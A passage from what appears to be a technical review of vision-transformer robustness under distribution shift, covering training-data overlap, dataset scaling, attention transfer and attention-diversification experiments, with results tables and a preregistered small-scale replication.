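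The procedure removes only close matches, so other images in the same style can remain in the training data. A sketch of a cat, for example, could still help the model to recognise a sketch of a dog. The retrained models all had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show whether convolutional networks depend more or less on overlap than ViTs do.

The results also show a problem with measuring the effective robustness of web-trained models. Adding ImageNet's training photographs to LAION raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 1.6 and on ImageNet-R by 0.3. Effective robustness fell despite these small gains because it is measured against a baseline that rises with clean accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are also somewhat out of distribution for a model that has never trained on ImageNet. Comparing such a ViT with an ImageNet-trained convolutional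 network at equal clean accuracy can therefore exaggerate the ViT's robustness.

Later experiments have controlled the training data more strictly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on chosen mixtures of image styles. One mixture contained almost only natural photographs, and another added several styles but excluded the one used for testing. CLIP generalised better from the more diverse mixture, so diversity can help even when the training data leave out the test style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP only on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in pretraining. Frequencies in the pretraining data still predicted performance on these combinations.

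*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP has probably seen most of the styles in existing benchmarks. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets further from ImageNet. The paper calls for more demanding tests for such models. LAION-C addresses the same concern by using distortions that are rare on the web.

### Whether ViTs gain more from data

Attention and data may also work together. If attention assumes less about images than convolution does, a ViT should gain more than a convolutional network from a larger dataset. Writing $r$ for the robustness score of each model, the difference in gains is

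$$\Delta=(r_{\text{ViT,large}}-r_{\text{ViT,small}})-(r_{\text{CNN,large}}-r_{\text{CNN,small}})$$

where "small" and "large" refer to the datasets. In Ghosal and colleagues' results, ViT-S gained 38.8 points and the similarly sized BiT-50x1 gained 11.6, so Δ is 27.2 points. But the training recipe changed along with the data for the transformers, because DeiT and ViT use different augmentation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the recipe.

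Bhojanapalli and colleagues' 2021 results cover three datasets. The table shows how many points ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 gained at each step.

| Change in pretraining data | Model | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 8.6 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| | ResNet-101x3 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 24.7 | 15.9 |
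| | ResNet-101x3 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 26.7 | 15.2 |

The ViT gained much more from the first step, but the two models gained about equally from the second. If attention simply made better use of data, the ViT should have gained more from the second step too. The results fit a narrower explanation: a large ViT performs especially badly when trained on ImageNet alone with an older recipe, and recovers once it has enough images. DeiT's recipe recovers some of the same performance through augmentation, without new images.

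Li and colleagues separated the number of distinct images from the length of training, which usually increase together. When each encoder saw every image once, ResNet-50 beat ViT-B/32 on small datasets and lost to it on large ones. When they kept the number of training steps the same, ViT-B/32 led at every dataset size, and all five architectures gained about equally from more distinct images. The ViT's disadvantage on small datasets in the single-pass runs therefore seems to come largely from too little training. Longer training can also affect robustness by itself. On a dataset of 25 million pairs, doubling training from 16 to 32 passes did not improve a ViT's clean accuracy but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

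Their linear-classifier tests give more support to an interaction between architecture and dataset size. The Mixer led on datasets of fewer than 100 million images, while ViT-B/32 did better on larger ones, particularly under shift. Larger ViTs also kept improving with additional images after smaller ones had stopped. *ViTamin* found that, with 512 million training samples, going from a base to a large model raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 6.4 points for ViT and 3.6 for ConvNeXt. This is evidence that ViTs make better use of extra parameters when data are plentiful, but the comparison measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not effective robustness.

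## Changing the attention itself and measuring the effect

If the pattern of attention makes a ViT robust, giving another ViT the same pattern should make it robust too. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* by training a ViT from scratch to use a pretrained ViT's attention maps. The new ViT was as accurate as a fine-tuned copy of the pretrained one on clean images, but less accurate on shifted images. Because experiments of this kind compare ViTs with other ViTs, they can show whether the pattern of attention affects robustness, but not whether attention explains ViTs' lead over convolutional networks.

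### How attention transfer works

An attention map is the matrix of weights that a head computes for an image, with one row for each patch. Patches exchange information only through these maps, so attention transfer gives the student the teacher's pattern of which patches take information from which others, while the student learns its own features.

Li and colleagues used a ViT-L teacher pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), a model that learns without labels by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. They transferred its attention in two ways. In attention copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's maps directly. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and an extra term in the loss penalises differences from the teacher's:

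$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\Big\langle-\sum_{j}A^{t}_{ij}\ln A^{s}_{ij}\Big\rangle_{h,i}$$

Here $A^t_{ij}$ and $A^s_{ij}$ are the attention weights from patch i to patch j in the teacher and the student. The angle brackets denote an average over heads h and patches i, the outer sum runs over layers l, and λ sets the strength of the term.

Suppose the teacher's weights for one patch are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student's are all one third. The inner sum is then 1.10. If the student matched the teacher, the sum would be 0.83, the lowest possible value. The difference of 0.27 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of weights are identical.

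Li and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch and with fine-tuning, which starts from all the teacher's weights. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Training of ViT-L | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 | 32.0 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 72.4 |
| Attention copy | 85.1 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 43.1 | 75.5 |
| Attention distillation | 85.7 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 42.9 | 75.9 |
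| Fine-tuning | 85.7 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 45.2 | 76.4 |

Attention copy recovered 78% of the clean accuracy that fine-tuning gains over training from scratch, and distillation recovered all of it. Since the distilled and fine-tuned models have equal clean accuracy, their scores under shift are directly comparable. The distilled model scores 2 to 3 points lower than the fine-tuned model on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, where the gap is half a point. It keeps about two thirds of fine-tuning's gain on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about nine tenths on ImageNet-A.

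Li and colleagues concluded that the teacher's features help under shift, even though the student can do without them on clean images. The student's features were no more similar to the fine-tuned model's than those of a ViT trained from scratch. But fine-tuning also changes the attention maps, so a difference in either features or attention could explain the difference in robustness. Testing a student that copies the fine-tuned model's attention under shift would separate these explanations. Li and colleagues trained such a student but report only its accuracy on clean images, which was 85.6%.

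They also ran a test similar to the frozen-attention test that would isolate the effect of image-dependent weights. When they averaged the teacher's attention maps over many images and gave the student the same maps for every image, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 79.7%. Image-dependent weights therefore matter a great deal for this student, at least on clean images. A model might still learn good fixed weights of its own, as an MLP-Mixer does.

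The teacher's attention patterns are also partly specific to its training images. With a teacher pretrained on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, attention copy reached 83.1% on ImageNet, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. On iNaturalist 2017, a set of plant and animal photographs, an ImageNet-pretrained teacher gave 69.3% with attention distillation and 75.9% with fine-tuning.

### When attention transfer fails

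In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families of ViTs. Students taught by seven of the families did better than students trained from scratch, by up to 13.9 points, while those taught by the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse, by up to 5.1 points. Most runs lasted only 20 epochs, but the split remained when they trained selected students for 100. They tested the students from the longer runs on shifted images, with the following accuracies in per cent.

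| Teacher for attention distillation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 63.9 |
| DeiT-S | 17.6 | 42.3 | 29.7 | 69.5 |
| DINO-S | 17.2 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2-S | 6.0 | 32.8 | 19.5 | 61.4 |
| DINOv2-S with registers | 5.8 | 32.2 | 19.0 | 61.6 |

The students' clean accuracy rose and fell in the same way, so these results do not show a separate effect on robustness. Still, the outcome depends on more than the teacher.

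Qin and colleagues traced the failures to architectural components that the four problematic families have and the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, uses LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a layer's output by a learned factor, and CLIP has an extra normalisation layer. Adding the teacher's components to the student, with random initial values, turned the loss into a gain for all four families. The same components lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points when the student trained without a teacher, so the gain was not simply due to a better student architecture.

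Without the missing components, the distilled students matched the teacher's attention closely in early layers but not in the last three. The transfer was incomplete in those cases, so the poor results are weak evidence about the value of the teacher's attention. Qin and colleagues describe their version of attention copy as freezing the teacher's projection weights in the student. This would not reproduce the teacher's maps exactly, because the queries and keys also depend on the student's own features. Their distillation results don't depend on this detail and show the same split.

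How well a teacher's attention located the object in an image did not predict whether attention transfer worked. Qin and colleagues measured localization scores of 79.9% for DINO-B, 69.8% for DINOv2-B, 68.9% for CLIP-B and 51.6% for DeiT-B, but transfer worked with DINO and DeiT and failed with DINOv2 and CLIP.

### A smaller experiment with three seeds

In an August 2026 preprint, Ponnock repeated Li and colleagues' comparison with a ViT-S on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. The ViT-S has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Li and colleagues' ViT-L. The ViT-S student and its MAE teacher have the same architecture, which avoids the mismatch that Qin and colleagues found. Ponnock compared training from scratch, fine-tuning and attention distillation, with three random seeds each. Before training any of these models, he registered his hypotheses, his stopping rule and a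 threshold of 1 point for a meaningful gap in robustness.

The distilled students copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly. On unseen images, the average KL divergence between their attention and the teacher's was 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned models, which had started from the teacher's weights, and 2.15 for those trained from scratch. Imperfect copying therefore cannot explain any remaining difference in robustness.

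Ponnock measured robustness as the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. He stopped a run when clean accuracy had not improved by at least 0.1 points for 25 epochs, and this rule ended the three distilled runs at very different times. He later repeated each run with the same seed but without this rule, for the planned 300 epochs. The repeated runs matched the originals exactly until the originals stopped. In the table, the gap is the fine-tuned model's ratio minus the distilled model's, in percentage points.

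| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the rule stopped distillation | 145 | 220 | 290 |
| Clean accuracy, distilled, early stopping | 82.5% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Clean accuracy, distilled, full schedule | 88.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Robustness gap, early stopping | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Robustness gap, full schedule | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

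With early stopping, fine-tuning led by more than the registered threshold for every seed. After the full schedule, it did so only for seed 2, and narrowly, with an average gap of 0.6 points across seeds. Treating the three seeds as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 1.8 points, so a small advantage for fine-tuning remains possible.

### Does robustness mature later than accuracy?

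Ponnock's explanation is that robustness develops more slowly than clean accuracy, so a stopping rule based only on accuracy triggers too soon. In the seed 0 run, the redundancy of the attention maps (how alike their rows are) settled by epoch 24. Clean accuracy reached 93% of its final value by epoch 119, and the robustness ratio peaked at epoch 294. Between epochs 119 and 174, the ratio rose by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.2.

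This description depends on using the ratio as the score. With residuals instead, the trend with training length reverses, and the early-stopping gaps for seeds 0 and 1 change sign, putting the distilled students ahead. Ponnock made this check after seeing the results, and his 24 models are too few and too similar for a reliable baseline. Still, the check means that robustness has not been shown to mature late regardless of the score used.

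Comparing checkpoints with equal clean accuracy avoids the problem. When Ponnock matched each early-stopped student with an earlier checkpoint of the fine-tuned model, the gaps were 2.4, −1.5 and 0.5 points, instead of 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8. Much of the early gap therefore came from comparing the distilled students with more accurate models. At the highest accuracy both methods reached, the gaps were 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5 points.

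These results do not account for the gap that Li and colleagues found. Their distilled model completed a 200-epoch schedule and matched the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy, so neither early stopping nor unequal accuracy can explain its lower scores. Ponnock suggests that a ViT-L may need a longer schedule. If the gap remained after longer training, his explanation would apply only to small models.

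The average over four test sets also hides differences between them. After the full schedule, fine-tuning still led on ImageNet-A by 2.5 to 3.8 points, while distillation led on ImageNet-R by up to 2.2 points. On ImageNet-C, which Ponnock treated as a secondary test, the fine-tuned model kept 75.5% of its clean accuracy, the distilled students about 71% and a model trained from scratch 72.2%. These figures include only one fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch, but they show no sign that copying attention helps with corruptions. Yet the distilled students' attention changed least when Ponnock corrupted the images, so stable attention evidently does not guarantee stable predictions.

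On drawings, by contrast, copied attention seems to help. The distilled student with seed 0 had lower clean accuracy at epoch 145 than the model trained from scratch for 300 epochs (82.5% against 85.0%), but its ratios imply that it classified more ImageNet-Sketch images correctly (32.7% against 27.2%). The teacher was trained only on ImageNet-100 images, so this gain does not come from a larger dataset. Ponnock emphasises that routing does not account for the full benefit of fine-tuning, but his results suggest that it accounts for part of it.

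### Making the rows of an attention map more diverse

Attention transfer replaces whole attention maps, while Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) changed one property of them in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*. They observed that in many ViTs nearly all patches attend to the same few patches, and that adding noise to the image can completely change which ones. If a prediction relies on a few patches and noise damages them, the damage spreads to all the patches that attend to them.

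Cross-row redundancy measures how similar the rows of an attention map are. For a map with N patches, Guo and colleagues set every weight below τ/N to zero, which gives the rows $\hat A_i$. They then average the cosine similarity between each row and the mean row $\bar A$:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}$$

With τ = 2, the value used in the paper, R includes only attention weights that are at least twice the uniform weight. If every patch attends only to the same patch, all rows are identical and R is 1. If each patch attends only to itself, R is 0.58 with three patches and 0.07 with 196. The attention diversification loss is the average of R over the layers, and training adds it to the ordinary classification loss, scaled by a coefficient.

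Guo and colleagues added this loss to two ViTs designed for robustness, RVT and the fully attentional network (FAN). ImageNet-C scores are mean corruption errors, where lower is better, and the other scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| RVT-B with diversification loss | 82.6 | 45.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 |
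| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 52.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with diversification loss | 84.0 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 54.2 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so better classification in general does not explain the gains. But the gains are small, and the table gives only one score per model, without variation between training runs. Guo and colleagues also compared values of τ on ImageNet-C itself. FAN's corruption error fell by 1.7 points with τ = 2 but by only 0.6 with τ = 3, so part of the reported gain may come from choosing τ on the same benchmark.

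The simplest smoothing explanation fits only some of the evidence. In FAN, the loss reduced the error on Gaussian noise from 40.1 to 35.6 and barely changed the error on most kinds of blur, as smoothing would predict. But in the example attention maps, patches attended more to themselves after training with the loss, so they averaged less over other patches.

### Ponnock's dose test

Ponnock predicted that reducing redundancy would narrow the robustness gap between his distilled students and fine-tuned models, and he used the diversification loss to test this. He added the loss at four strengths, again with three seeds each, and compared every model with an ordinary distilled student that had the same seed and nearly the same clean accuracy. He either chose a matching accuracy for each pair or used 82.5% for all of them. The last two columns give the average change in the robustness ratio,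 in percentage points.

| Weight of the loss | Change in redundancy | Robustness, accuracy matched per pair | Robustness, common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.29 | −0.57 |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.75 | +0.82 |
| 1.0 | −0.0100 | +0.23 | −0.37 |
| 3.0 | −0.0247 | −0.03 | −0.55 |

Redundancy fell steadily as the dose increased, and the sharpness of the individual rows barely changed. The top dose lowered redundancy by slightly more than half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models (0.0445), but robustness showed no trend. Ponnock concluded that the distilled students' disadvantage probably lies in their features, but noted that he had not measured them directly.

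This conclusion is limited because the test changed attention in only one direction. The fine-tuned models had more redundant attention than the distilled students (0.513 against 0.468), and the loss widened this gap by reducing the students' redundancy to 0.444. The test therefore shows the effect of making attention more diverse than the teacher's, but not of making it more like that of the fine-tuned models.

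### What the null result excludes

Ponnock reports 95% intervals that extend between 2.6 and 7.7 points either side of the average changes. His results for the individual seeds reproduce these as t-intervals. For three seeds whose paired differences have standard deviation s, the half-width is

$$\frac{4.30\,s}{\sqrt{3}}=2.48\,s$$

so s lies between about 1.0 and 3.1 points. To detect a true effect of size δ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation requires

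$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds. For an effect of 1 point, this gives roughly 9 seeds with the smallest standard deviation and 75 with the largest. An exact calculation with the t-distribution would require a few more.

At the highest dose, with accuracy matched within each pair, the three differences were +1.7, −1.6 and −0.1 points. Their interval runs from about −4.1 to +4.1, so the data rule out only large effects. Guo and colleagues reported gains of 1.1 to 2.3 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which fall inside that interval. They also left the attention free to change, whereas Ponnock's students had to stay close to a teacher's attention maps, so his result does not refute theirs.

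Comparing one dose with another is more precise because, at the common accuracy, all models of one seed have the same ordinary student as their baseline, and its random variation cancels when one result is subtracted from another. Between the lowest and the highest dose, robustness changed by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1 points for the three seeds, while redundancy fell by a further 0.022. Ponnock puts the measurement noise of a single pair at 0.5 to 1 point, so such close agreement must be partly luck. Still, it is better evidence than the wide intervals for his claim that there is no steady dose effect of 1 point or more. The comparison applies to partly trained models, and the differences are much more scattered when accuracy is matched separately for each pair.

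### Other changes to attention

Several studies change how a ViT computes its attention weights instead of adding a loss. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) compared five kinds of attention within a ViT on noisy and corrupted images. Doubly stochastic attention, which makes both the weights each patch gives and the weights it receives sum to one, was the most robust. In ordinary attention, if all 196 patches give half their weight to the same patch, that patch receives a total weight of 98. Doubly stochastic attention prevents this concentration, which is the problem Guo and colleagues identified. However, the study measures robustness by relative performance rather than absolute accuracy. Ordinary softmax attention often had the higher absolute accuracy, so doubly stochastic attention is not necessarily the better choice on corrupted images.

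van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, made attention more selective. Alongside the usual softmax weights $A^+$, they compute weights $A^-$ from the same scores with the sign reversed, so that poorly matching patches get the most weight. They then subtract one from the other:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\max(A^{+}_{ij}-\alpha A^{-}_{ij},\,\epsilon)$$

The constant ε is almost zero, α is learned during training, and a final step rescales each row to sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the reversed ones are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With α = 1, its initial value, nearly all the weight goes to the first patch.

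They trained a ViT-S and a DeiT-S from scratch with and without this change, keeping the code and training settings the same. This tests the attention mechanism more cleanly than comparing published models does. They report that the change focused attention on objects, reduced reliance on shortcuts and improved generalisation under shift. If selecting fewer patches helps, averaging over many patches cannot be the main source of robustness under those shifts. It would also be useful to test the modified models on images with noise in the object itself, where averaging should matter most.

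Other work changes what the heads learn or which of them the model uses. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023) penalised heads in the same layer for responding to the same changes in the input. This improved robustness to distribution shift, and robustness improved further when heads that relied on spurious features were removed at test time. Like the diversification loss, the penalty affects the features the model learns as well as its attention, so the gain may not come from better routing.

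Interventions on trained models can separate the effect of the attention weights from the effect of the information they carry. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) located image regions that a ViT used as shortcuts, then suppressed their contribution and amplified the contribution of task-relevant regions. Changing only the value vectors, which hold the information that attention averages, worked best. Interventions that also changed the queries, keys and feed-forward outputs reduced accuracy. This fits Ponnock's view that the content of the features matters more than how attention routes them, although changing a trained model's attention weights may also disrupt computations that depend on them.

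Attention can also change without a general gain in robustness. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and Hadfield-Menell (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on images with low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions. The model's attention changed, and it became more accurate on new images with the corruptions it had trained on, but not on images with other kinds of corruption.
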